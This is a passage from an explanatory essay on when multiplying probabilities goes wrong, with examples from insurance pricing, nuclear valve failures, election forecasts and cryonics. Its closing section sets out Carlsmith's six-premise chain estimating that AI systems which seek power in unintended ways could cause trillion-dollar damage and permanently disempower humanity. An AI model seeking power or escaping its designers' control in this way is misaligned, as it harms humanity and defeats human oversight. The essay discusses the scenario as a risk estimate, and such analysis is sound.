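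An insurer can still misjudge severity itself from the pooled average. Blier-Wong simulated a million policies with half a claim each on average and an underlying mean severity of 100, and made claims larger on policies with more of them (a rank correlation of 0.24). Fitting the severity distribution to the pooled claims would overstate its mean by roughly 25%. But that higher figure gives the correct total, and multiplying the expected number of claims by 100 would give a total about 20% too low. In real insurance portfolios, according to Blier-Wong, policies with more claims typically have smaller ones, so using the underlying mean would typically make the total too high.

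Individual premiums can still be wrong when the total is correct. In a bonus-malus system, a driver's premium rises after claims and falls after claim-free years. *Designing a Bonus-Malus system reflecting the claim size* (2020) describes a common way to set the premium, which is to multiply the driver's predicted number of claims by the average claim severity in the risk class. This is justified only if claim frequency and severity are independent. According to the paper, the bias can be considerable when they are strongly dependent.

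*Connecting actuarial judgment to probabilistic learning techniques with graph theory* (2020) suggests correcting for dependence that comes from a missing common cause by including that cause as a rating factor, a characteristic that insurers use to set premiums. If frequency and severity are independent among policies with the same rating factors, an insurer can model them separately and multiply the results. In the two-group example, the missing rating factor is the group, and including it in both models makes every score right. This is harder when nobody has recorded the common cause.

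### Conditions for a correct total

The two-term identity implies that the total is correct if the predicted severities are right on average over the events that happened and the probability errors average zero when weighted by predicted severity.

The second requirement is an instance of *multiaccuracy*, a property that computer scientists developed to make predictions fair to different groups. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, define it for a predictor $p(x)$, an outcome $y$ and a set of functions $c(x)$. For every function in the set, the predictor must satisfy

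$$\big|E[c(x)\,(y - p(x))]\big| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. If $c$ is the predicted severity and $\tau$ is zero, this is exactly the condition that removes the second error term.

The definition limits $c$ to values between −1 and 1, so the severities in the example have to be divided by 10,000. The tolerance then has to be very small, because even $\tau = 0.001$ allows an error in the average loss of up to 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per case, a fifth of the true value.

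Multiaccuracy is fairly easy to achieve. Casacuberta and colleagues note that standard regression methods guarantee it for the functions they use as inputs. If an analyst fits a logistic regression for the probability and includes the predicted severity as an input, the second error term is zero on the data used for fitting, even if the model has the wrong shape. On new data the term is only approximately zero, and large severities magnify whatever error remains. Such a model probably won't be calibrated by score without a further correction, so multiaccuracy and calibration need separate checks.

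Höltgen's condition from the first section, calibration within each group of equal stakes, also makes the second term zero. Höltgen shows that when the condition holds only approximately, the permitted error in a group's number of events is inversely proportional to its stakes. Suppose the total in the example may be off by 50,000, or 1%, and each group may contribute half of that. The predicted number of events can then be off by 2,500 in the ordinary group but by only 2.5 in the severe group. Chance alone would change the number of severe events by more than that, since the number of events in 1,000 independent cases, each with a probability of 0.5, has a standard deviation of about 16.

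### Conditions for every score to be right

A correct total can still hide wrong scores for individual groups, so a stronger condition is needed if the scores themselves are to be calibrated. It has two parts:

- Among all cases with the same pair of scores $(p, s)$, the event happens with frequency $p$.
- Among the cases with that pair of scores in which the event happened, the average loss is $s$.

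The average loss for these cases is then the frequency of the event times the average loss when it happens:

$$E[AL \mid p, s] = P(A = 1 \mid p, s) \times E[L \mid A = 1, p, s] = p \times s$$

The product is therefore right for every pair of scores, and so for every value of the product and for the total. The same argument works for more factors, provided each one is calibrated for every combination of the scores among the cases in which all the earlier events occurred. The two-group example fails the first part, because half of the cases with $p = 0.00599$ and $s = 10{,}000$ have the event.

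The restriction to cases in which the earlier events occurred comes from the chain rule. For cases with identical inputs, Höltgen shows that a predictor calibrated for B and for "A and B" is calibrated for A given B, over the cases where B occurred, only if its predictions obey that rule. More generally, applying the rules of probability to calibrated predictions gives calibrated predictions for related events.

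Höltgen's more general derivation lets the inputs vary between cases but keeps P(B) the same in every case. At one step it replaces the sum of the conditional predictions over the cases where B occurs with P(B) times their sum over all cases. That is valid only if the conditional predictions have the same average over the cases where B occurs as over all cases. The two-group example violates this condition. Dividing its losses by 10,000 turns them into conditional probabilities of 0.001 and 1, which are exactly right in each group. P(B) = 0.00599 is also calibrated, but the average product is again 76 times too low.

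*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves that products of calibrated predictions remain calibrated under a different condition, which is that each prediction concerns its own pair of inputs and outcome and the pairs are independent. This would hold for a forecast of rain in one country multiplied by a forecast of an unrelated football match in another. It rarely holds for a risk score, because the factors describe the same loan or the same target.

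### Training and testing for the stronger condition

One way to make a factor calibrated given another score is to use that score as an input. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) shows why this works for a sequence of forecasts. If a model learns to predict an outcome from inputs that include an earlier forecast, its best possible prediction is calibrated for every value of that forecast. This assumes a standard loss function, such as squared error, and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. For a product score, the probability model would take the predicted severity as an input, and the severity model, trained on the events, would take the predicted probability. With limited data, the calibration will only be approximate.

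Testing the condition takes a lot of data because the data have to cover the combinations of scores. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study a related property, which requires a forecast to be calibrated whatever other forecasters predict for the same outcome. They simulated an existing test in which two forecasters each choose one of five probability ranges, giving 25 combinations. The first forecaster always chose the range that contained the true probability, so it should have passed.

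| Observations | Runs in which the forecaster passed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% |

Some combinations are so rare that their observed frequencies fall outside the right range by chance, and this test makes no allowance for that. Strähl and Ziegel develop other tests, but there would still be too little data on rare combinations, which in a product score may be the ones with the largest losses.

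### Sums and averages

Unlike a product, the sum of two predictions that are each calibrated on average is always calibrated on average too, because expected values add even when the quantities depend on each other. But the sum may still not be calibrated by score.

DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, give a counterexample from online platforms, which often add weighted predictions of clicks, likes and comments to rank posts. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent scores for two outcomes, each normally distributed around zero, so that a score of 0 means an average outcome. The outcomes are

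$$Y_1 = S_1 + S_2, \qquad Y_2 = S_2 + \text{noise}$$

Each score is calibrated for its own outcome. When $S_1$ is 1, for example, $Y_1$ is 1 on average, because $S_2$ averages zero. But the combined outcome is $S_1 + 2S_2$ plus noise, and among cases where the combined score $S_1 + S_2$ is 2, $S_2$ averages 1, so the combined outcome averages 3. Over all cases, the combined score and the combined outcome both average zero, so the sum is still calibrated on average.

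DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is calibrated by score if each score is right on average for every combination of the scores, the same kind of condition as for products. Replacing each score with the average of its outcome within each combination meets this condition. In the example, the corrected scores are $S_1 + S_2$ for the first outcome and $S_2$ for the second. The correction works for any weights, but the data it needs grow quickly with the number of scores. Three scores with ten levels each have 1,000 combinations.

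### Averaging forecasts of the same event

Averaging several forecasts of one event is different from multiplying factors. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two forecasts are each calibrated by score and the four combinations of their values are equally common.

| Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Average | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
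| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

When the first forecast is 0.25, the actual chance is 0 or 0.5 equally often, which averages 0.25. But when the average of the two forecasts is 0.25, the event never happens. The forecasts rest on different information, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Averaging them does not account for this, so the result is not extreme enough.

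Averaging models harms calibration more in some cases than in others. In a simulation by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the average of two nearly calibrated models was substantially less well calibrated than either model. In their test on German credit data, averaging made little difference. Squared miscalibration was 0.013 for the average, compared with 0.012 and 0.014 for the two models.

In the table, the average forecast is 0.5 over all cases, and the event happens half of the time, so the predicted number of events is correct. Multiplying the two forecasts would give an average of 0.25 and predict half as many events as occur. Multiplying probabilities is meant for finding the chance that several events all happen, and here there is only one event. By the chain rule, the second factor would have to be the probability of the event given that it happens, which is 1.

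A forecast that is good enough to predict the number of events can still give a badly wrong total when it is multiplied by other factors. In the two-group example, suppose an analyst averages the uniform probability of 0.00599 with the correct probability for each group. The predicted number of events is still right, but multiplying the averaged probabilities by the exact severities gives a loss of 25.3 per case, about half of the true 50.01.

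## What happens when the same data or judgement feeds several factors?

A nuclear plant may have two valves of the same design, one behind the other, and engineers usually estimate both failure rates from the same records. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is also too low for the other. This shared error makes the product of the two estimates too low on average, even when each estimate is the correct mean of the failure rates the engineers consider possible.

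Nuclear engineers call the effect *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It arises in *probabilistic risk assessment*, where analysts list the combinations of failures that would damage a reactor's core, multiply the probabilities within each combination and add the products. The total is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core damage events per year.

### One uncertain rate, used twice

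The correlation comes from pooled data, according to *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Engineers typically estimate one pump's failure rate from experience with all similar pumps, so all of them have the same uncertain failure rate in the model.

Suppose two valves have the same failure probability $q$, which is either 0.001 or 0.019 with equal chances. Its mean is 0.01, and squaring the mean gives 0.0001 for the chance that both valves fail. But that chance is really either 0.000001 or 0.000361, which averages 0.000181. In general,

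$$E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + V(q)$$

This is the covariance formula from the previous section with the same quantity in both places. A variance is never negative, so squaring the mean gives too low a result whenever $q$ is uncertain. This happens even if the valves don't influence each other, as in the example, where they fail independently whatever the true value of $q$.

Nuclear analysts often describe the width of an uncertainty by its *range factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has standard deviation $s$, the range factor is $e^{1.645s}$. The true mean for $n$ identical parts then exceeds the product of their means by a factor of

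$$\frac{E[q^n]}{E[q]^n} = e^{n(n-1)s^2/2}$$

| Range factor | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 |

A range factor of 10 is realistic for some valves. Bozoki and Kohut (1987), in *Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), studied valves in series that keep high-pressure reactor water out of low-pressure pipes. For leaks of at least 100 gallons per minute, they used a median failure rate of 0.00158 per year and a range factor of 10. The mean rate was 0.00420, and the mean of the squared rate was 0.000125. Squaring the mean gives 0.0000176, which is too low by a factor of 7.1. For three such valves, their figures show that cubing the mean gives a result too low by a factor of about 356, which matches the table apart from rounding.

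The gap in the final answer also depends on how the rate enters the formula. For two valves in series, Bozoki and Kohut calculate the yearly frequency of a double failure as

$$\lambda^2 T + 2\lambda d$$

Here $\lambda$ is the failure rate, $T$ is the time between tests in years, and $d$ is the chance that the second valve fails when the first one gives way and exposes it to full pressure. The first term covers two random failures between the same two tests. With their values of 1/3 for $T$ and 0.000281 for $d$, the mean frequency is 0.000044 per line. Squaring the mean rate would give 0.0000082, which is too low by a factor of 5.3. That factor is below 7.1 because the second term contains the uncertain rate only once.

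Analysts can avoid the error with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain rates and averages the results. EPRI's guide explains that each trial should draw one value and use it for every part that shares the data. Drawing a separate value for each valve would produce the same underestimate as before.

Shared judgement has the same effect, though an expert's errors about two parts will probably be only partly shared. If the two log errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$, the product of the means is too low by a factor of $e^{r s_1 s_2}$. With a range factor of 10 for both estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is a factor of 2.7.

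### The opposite bias in repeated sampling

The bias changes sign if the true values are fixed and the estimates vary. Let $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ be unbiased estimates of $x$ and $y$, meaning that each would be right on average if analysts collected new data many times. Then

$$E[\hat{x}\hat{y}] = xy + \text{Cov}(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$$

If the errors in the factors are positively correlated, the product is too high on average. Using one estimate twice is the extreme case, because the covariance then equals the estimate's variance.

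For example, suppose a type of valve has a true failure probability of 0.01, and many analysts each test it 100 times and square the observed failure rate to estimate the probability of a double failure. The number of failures has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.99, so its square averages 1.99. The analysts' estimates therefore average 0.000199, about twice the true value of 0.0001.

An analyst who has seen one failure in 100 tests still doesn't know the true failure probability $q$. If the analyst considered all values of $q$ equally likely before the tests, the mean of $q$ is now 2/102, or 0.0196, and the mean of $q^2$ is 0.000571. Squaring the mean of $q$ gives 0.000384, which is about a third too low.

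Both results are correct, but they have different uses. The repeated-sampling result shows whether a method would be right on average if many analysts applied it to new data while the truth stayed the same, which is useful for testing a method on simulated data. The state-of-knowledge result gives the average risk over all the true values that remain plausible after seeing the data. A plant operator needs the second result, because the operator has only one set of records and has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

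Applying the wrong correction can be dangerous. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the unbiased estimate of $q^2$ is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With one failure in 100 tests, the formula gives zero. It is right on average over many sets of tests, but an engineer who relied on it here would treat a double failure as impossible.

### One event that disables several parts

State-of-knowledge correlation is easy to confuse with *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a shared manufacturing history among the possible causes of common-cause failure. They note that such failures can often dominate random hardware failures.

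Learning the exact failure rate would remove the state-of-knowledge correlation, because there would be no shared uncertainty, but a fire could still destroy both valves.

The two effects can occur together. Suppose two valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0042 with a range factor of 10, and 5% of the failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause gives a 0.00021 probability that both fail. Independent failures of both valves add 0.00011 on average, but only 0.000016 if the analyst squares the mean. Squaring the mean therefore gives a total of 0.00023 instead of 0.00032, which is too low by a factor of 1.4. Without the common cause, the total would be too low by a factor of 7.1. The common-cause term contains the uncertain probability only once, so squaring the mean doesn't affect it.

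Bozoki and Kohut did not add a separate common-cause term for their valves. When the first valve fails, the second immediately comes under pressure, and if it then fails too, the two failures are practically simultaneous. They argue that $d$ already covers this case if the analyst chooses its value appropriately.

Human errors can also share a cause. For example, one operator might have a medical problem that affects every step. When analysts want to leave out an accident sequence because it requires several operator errors, the current version (2017) of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, first published in 2009) suggests a minimum joint probability of 1 in 100,000 for those errors. Multiplying separate error rates could easily give a lower figure, but analysts who want to use one have to justify it with a detailed study of the dependence.

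Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency*, raise a different objection, about dependence between factors. Core damage frequency is the rate of *initiating events*, such as equipment failures or storms, multiplied by the share that get past the plant's protections. Analysts commonly estimate this share as the fraction of time the protections are down. That is correct only if initiating events are no more frequent when the protections are down than at other times. If the protections are down 1% of the time and initiating events are three times as frequent then, 2.9% of the events find the protections down, so the 1% estimate is almost three times too low.

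Wortman and colleagues show that the error in the usual calculation equals the long-run covariance between the unavailability of the protections and the momentary rate of initiating events. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so the covariance can't be calculated from plant records. They conclude that the usual calculation is too optimistic and that regulators should not use core damage frequency. But the covariance could be negative, for example if an operator services the protections only when initiating events are unlikely.

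### The effect on a plant's total risk

A sevenfold error in one product usually makes little difference to the total. EPRI found that accounting for the state-of-knowledge correlation (SOKC) raised core damage frequency by less than 10% in several plant models. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) gives two reasons why the effect tends to be small.

The first is that many combinations of failures contribute to core damage, and only some contain parts with shared data. If those combinations make up a share $f$ of the calculated total and are too low by a factor of $R$, correcting them raises the total by a fraction $f(R-1)$. For pairs of parts with a range factor of 10, the increase stays below 10% if $f$ is below 1.6%. EPRI's own calculations give a limit on $f$ of about 2%, and about 18% for a range factor of 3. For three parts with a range factor of 10, the limit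 from the formula falls to 0.03%.

Choi's second reason is that plants increasingly use their own data. A plant that estimates separate failure rates for valves in different systems has fewer parts with the same rate. But each rate may also be less certain because it is based on fewer failures, which would widen the gap for the parts that still share data.

EPRI adds that models usually include common-cause failures of similar parts, and that these tend to contribute more to the mean than the state-of-knowledge correction does. In the two-valve example above, including a common cause reduced the gap from 7.1 to 1.4.

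Leaks past valves in series are an exception. EPRI warns that the effect can be significant when several valves rupture and reactor water escapes into a connected low-pressure system. Such a leak can bypass the containment building, so it may matter more for the release of radioactive material than for core damage frequency.

The effect can also be much larger when an operator estimates how a proposed change would alter the risk. Suppose double valve failures make up 1% of the calculated core damage frequency, and their contribution is underestimated by a factor of 7.1. Correcting it raises the total by only 6%. But if the operator proposes testing those valves less often, nearly all of the added risk would come from double valve failures, so the estimated increase may be about seven times too low.

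Choi points out that the error can also remove a combination from the model. Analysts discard combinations with very low probabilities to save computing time. If three valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0042, multiplying the means gives 0.000000074, while the true mean with a range factor of 10 is 0.000026. A cutoff of 1 in 10 million would remove this combination, although its true mean is more than 250 times the cutoff, and a later simulation couldn't correct the error because the combination would no longer be in the model.

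NRC guidance requires analysts either to include the state-of-knowledge correlation or to justify leaving it out as negligible. The NRC often compares a plant's mean risk with a limit, so it is mainly concerned with how uncertain failure rates change the mean. Choi reports that the requirement applies at every level of detail, and that analysts must check whether the correlation matters in the significant combinations. These are the largest ones that together make up 95% of core damage frequency, plus any that contributes more than 1% by itself. An analyst who ranks combinations by the product of their means could still miss a significant one because the product underestimates its contribution.

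EPRI prefers a full simulation, but it accepts the product of the means for a particular decision if none of the dominant combinations contains parts that share data.

### Partial dependence in earthquakes

An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so analysts have to decide how strongly failures in different components depend on each other. Suppose two components each have a 10% chance of failing in a given earthquake.

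| | Independent failures | Fully dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 19% | 10% |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% |

Assuming that two components are fully dependent, rather than independent, makes the risk look lower if the plant needs both and higher if one is a backup for the other. The same assumption can therefore be cautious for one system and optimistic for another.

Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, examined equipment where any single failure matters. Analysts traditionally group similar components, evaluate the weakest one and assume that the others fail with it. For two motor control centres on different floors, this method gave a median capacity of 1.22 g, so a peak ground acceleration of 1.22 times gravity would cause failure half of the time. Allowing for partial dependence lowered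 the estimate to 1.13 g.

The capacity of a steam generator's supports fell from 1.35 g to 1.23 g. The two critical components had almost equal capacities, 1.35 g and 1.36 g, so either could easily fail first. In further calculations, this drop shrank as one component became stronger than the other, and the weakest component's capacity became a better estimate of the whole group's.

Korlapati and colleagues cite an industry guide that recommends a correlation of 1 for identical backup equipment and 0 (independence) for everything else. Most of the groups they considered were not identical backups, but they judged that a correlation of 0 would overstate the risk for these groups and could distort comparisons between them.

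The Reed–McCann procedure divides the uncertainty about each component's capacity into a shared part and a part specific to that component. On the log scale, the variances of the two parts add up to the total variance. The procedure does this separately for lack of knowledge, such as doubts about a material or a calculation method, and for randomness, such as the way the ground shakes, which keeps shared error separate from physical dependence. In a textbook example with two identical tanks, each tank's log standard deviation is 0.30 for lack of knowledge and 0.20 for randomness, and the shared part is 0.15 in both cases. The correlation between the tanks is therefore 0.25 for lack of knowledge and 0.56 for randomness.

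The analyst then draws many pairs of median capacities that include the shared errors. For each pair, the analyst calculates the chance of failure at every level of shaking, averaging over the shared randomness. In tests by Korlapati and colleagues, the results for the two tanks stabilized after about 30 draws.

The size of the shared part is partly a judgement. Where similar electrical components had different uncertainties, Korlapati and colleagues used the smallest uncertainty as the shared part. Less sharing raises the chance that at least one component fails, so this choice was cautious for the equipment they studied. For a pair of backup components, it would make the risk look lower.

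## Why do long chains of steps so easily give wrong probabilities?

A *chain* is a sequence of steps that must all happen for an outcome to occur. By the chain rule, the chain's probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. The reactor examples involved multiplying two or three failure probabilities that engineers had estimated from plant records. Forecasters of one-off events sometimes multiply six or more probabilities, and often have little besides judgement to base them on.

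### Small errors in every step

Suppose ten steps each have a true probability of 0.95, and a forecaster rates each of them 0.9. Each rating is about 5% too low, but the forecaster's probability for the whole chain is 0.35 instead of 0.60. If each step instead has a true probability of 0.1 and the forecaster says 0.2, the result is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the true value.

| Steps | True value, 0.95 each | Estimate, 0.9 each | Estimate ÷ true value | Estimate ÷ true value if 0.1 is rated 0.2 |
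|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 1,048,576 |

A forecaster who pulls each step's probability towards the middle of the scale will understate the total for a chain of likely steps and overstate it for a chain of unlikely ones. In a mixed chain the errors partly cancel, but errors in unlikely steps change the total much more. Rating one step 0.2 instead of 0.1 doubles the total, and it takes about 13 steps rated 0.9 instead of 0.95 to cancel that.

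The same error can look small in a chain's chance of success and large in its chance of failure. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.995 and the forecaster says 0.99, the estimated chance of success is 0.904 instead of 0.951, which is 5% too low. The estimated chance of failure is 0.096 instead of 0.049, about twice the true value.

### Six stages for one candidate

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his calculation, which gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of the six remaining stages, or (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, about 1.6%, overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

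Silver later wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, according to a MetaFilter post, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). A modest change at each stage can produce a difference of that size. Raising each of six stages from 50% to 70% increases the result from about 1.6% to 12%, a factor of 7.5.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that every candidate had to pass similar stages, such as withstanding scrutiny and doing well in the early states. If all 17 original candidates had the same 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win the nomination, so 50% per stage can't be right for everyone. This doesn't rule out 2% for Trump, because Silver could have given the other candidates higher chances. He expected the party to go to great lengths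 to stop Trump in particular.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his criticism that people who multiply many stages use unconditional probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones, avoid values near 0 and 1, and leave out other routes to the outcome.

### Conditional probabilities that are too low

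A jar holds 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The probability that any one bean is blue is 1/3. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸ for the chance that all of them are blue, but the right answer is 1/3. If the first bean is blue, the rest are certain to be blue, so every factor after the first should be 1.

Election stages depend on each other less completely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.4. At the start, the probability of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as Silver's figure. But each stage the candidate passes is evidence of strength, so the conditional probability of passing the next stage rises.

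| Stage | Probability seen from the start | Probability after passing all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| **Product** | **0.016** | **0.110** |

The correct answer is 11%, seven times the product of the unconditional probabilities. The effect is the same as in the example of two valves with one uncertain failure rate, except that the shared unknown here is the candidate's strength.

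People who know the rule may still make the error. Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine a candidate winning the first four stages change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen. Kaufman agrees that this is a weakness of the method. In the example, a forecaster who raised each probability only half as far as necessary would get 4.6%, less than half of the right answer.

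Silver had raised his estimate to 12% or 13% by late January, just before the voting began, according to HotAir's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016). If Trump had passed two of the six stages by then, treating the other four as independent coin tosses would have given him a 6% chance of passing them all. In the invented example, that chance would be 38%.

Without information about dependence, unconditional probabilities may say very little about a chain. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on solving problems in steps, proves that if step $i$ succeeds with probability $\rho_i$, then

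$$1 - \sum_i (1 - \rho_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i \rho_i$$

The lower limit applies when no two steps can fail together, and the upper limit when every failure coincides with a failure of the weakest step. Ten steps at 0.95 give a range from 0.5 to 0.95. For six steps at 0.5, the lower limit is negative, so the chain's probability can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Silver's 1.6% is the value when the steps are independent. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam conclude that the strength of the dependence, which nobody knew, could completely dominate the prediction.

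Dependence can also make later steps less likely. A team that has used up its budget on the early stages of a project is less likely to finish the rest. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a paper on reasoning by AI language models, warns that success rates averaged over steps tested on their own may not hold in the situations that earlier steps produce. Its guarantee requires a minimum success rate at each stage from every correct starting point that the earlier stages can leave. The product of these minimums is then a lower limit on the whole chain's success rate, whether or not the stages are independent.

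### Probabilities near 1

Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.9, and someone divides it into 24 steps that must all hold. If a reader assigns each step 0.95, which sounds confident, the product is 0.95²⁴ = 0.29. To get 0.9, the reader would have to assign an average of about 0.996. Few people would assign a probability that high to a step they had only just considered, let alone to all 24.

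Changing the number of steps can therefore change the result. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more of them. This need not be deliberate. When Kaufman first estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him, he included so many categories for unspecified problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". He corrected this in a later version.

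Kaufman suggests checking the parts against the whole. Someone who gives a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they expect any war to be with both countries. The equivalent check for a chain is to estimate the whole directly and compare it with the product of the steps. A large gap means that at least one of the judgements is wrong, but doesn't show which one. In the 24-step example, a reader who says 0.9 for the whole and 0.95 for each step could be wrong about the whole or the steps, or could have ignored the dependence between the steps.

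Avoiding extreme probabilities can make a danger look too large as well as too small. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of someone who divides humanity's survival of advanced AI into a hundred separate years and decides that a 99% chance of survival feels reasonable for each year. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which implies about a 63% chance of catastrophe.

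Listing many ways something could happen also easily gives a wrong probability, because avoiding all of them is a chain too. If there are ten independent ways, each with a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. Rating each at 5% raises the estimate to 40%.

### Other routes to the outcome

A chain covers only the cases in which every listed step happens. If completing the chain always leads to the outcome, its probability is a lower limit for the outcome's probability:

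$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{P(\text{chain})}{P(\text{chain given outcome})}$$

If a chain has a probability of 5% and makes up three quarters of the outcome's total probability, the outcome has a probability of 6.7%. Leaving out the other routes causes a serious error only if the chain makes up a small part of the total. The estimate would be ten times too low only if the missing routes made up 90% of the total.

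Critics disagree about how much omitted routes mattered for Silver's forecast. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam object that losing one stage doesn't necessarily end a candidacy. Yudkowsky thinks omitted routes played no critical role in the Trump case, though he has often seen them matter in others. Kaufman's cryonics estimate left out the main alternative to scanning and simulating the brain, which was to revive the body physically. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance of working, so leaving it out made almost no difference.

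Sometimes the missing route is larger than the chain. Harms was responding to a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the risk of extinction from AI with goals that conflict with human ones. The blogger's estimate gave five ways for things to go well, with probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The chance that all five fail is

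$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.026$$

or 2.6%. The blogger separately gave an 8% chance to disaster from people misusing AI. The chain answers the blogger's narrower question, but anyone who used 2.6% as the risk of disaster from AI in general would leave out the larger part.

### The case for splitting a claim anyway

The chain rule is exact, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy. If the product is wrong, at least one input is wrong, or the chain describes a narrower event than the one the forecaster wants to predict. Bentham's Bulldog makes this defence. He says that he explicitly assumed the earlier stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities when an argument requires it. Harms replies that forecasters can tell themselves to condition on earlier stages and still not do it enough.

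Kaufman likewise says that his cryonics probabilities were conditional. For example, the probability he gave for his cryonics organisation going out of business applied only if society had not collapsed. He also says he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman's evidence that the method works comes from businesses, which often estimate how many visitors will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step. He says these estimates do fairly well and are much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But a business can count how many people reached each step and how many continued, as in the Taobao logs, so it can measure the conditional probabilities instead of imagining them. The success of these estimates doesn't show that people can supply good conditional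 probabilities for events that have never happened. Experiments on splitting judgements, covered in a later section, are more relevant to that.

A person who doesn't split a claim into steps may give it a probability of 0.9 without noticing that it requires 24 things to go right. Listing the steps at least shows what the person would have to believe, so other people can dispute individual steps.

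### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of six premises to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend would destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assigned each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
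| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how to gain power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
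| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He described the result of about 5% as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The geometric mean of the premises' probabilities is 46% for the low figure and 86% for the high one. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

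Carlsmith discussed the main objections in the report. When people estimate the later premises, they may fail to imagine the earlier ones being true, so they treat the premises as less related than they are. If they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises lowers the final probability. The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false, for example if people build such systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

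He accepted the last objection, called his figure a lower limit and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. This implies that roughly 70% to 85% of the risk he had in mind comes from scenarios in which all six premises hold. He answered the other two objections by saying that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, may also hide how many things have to happen. Multiplying may introduce bias, but that doesn't show that another method is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions.

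He also restated the argument with three premises:

- The systems become possible and affordable to build (65%).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would (35%).
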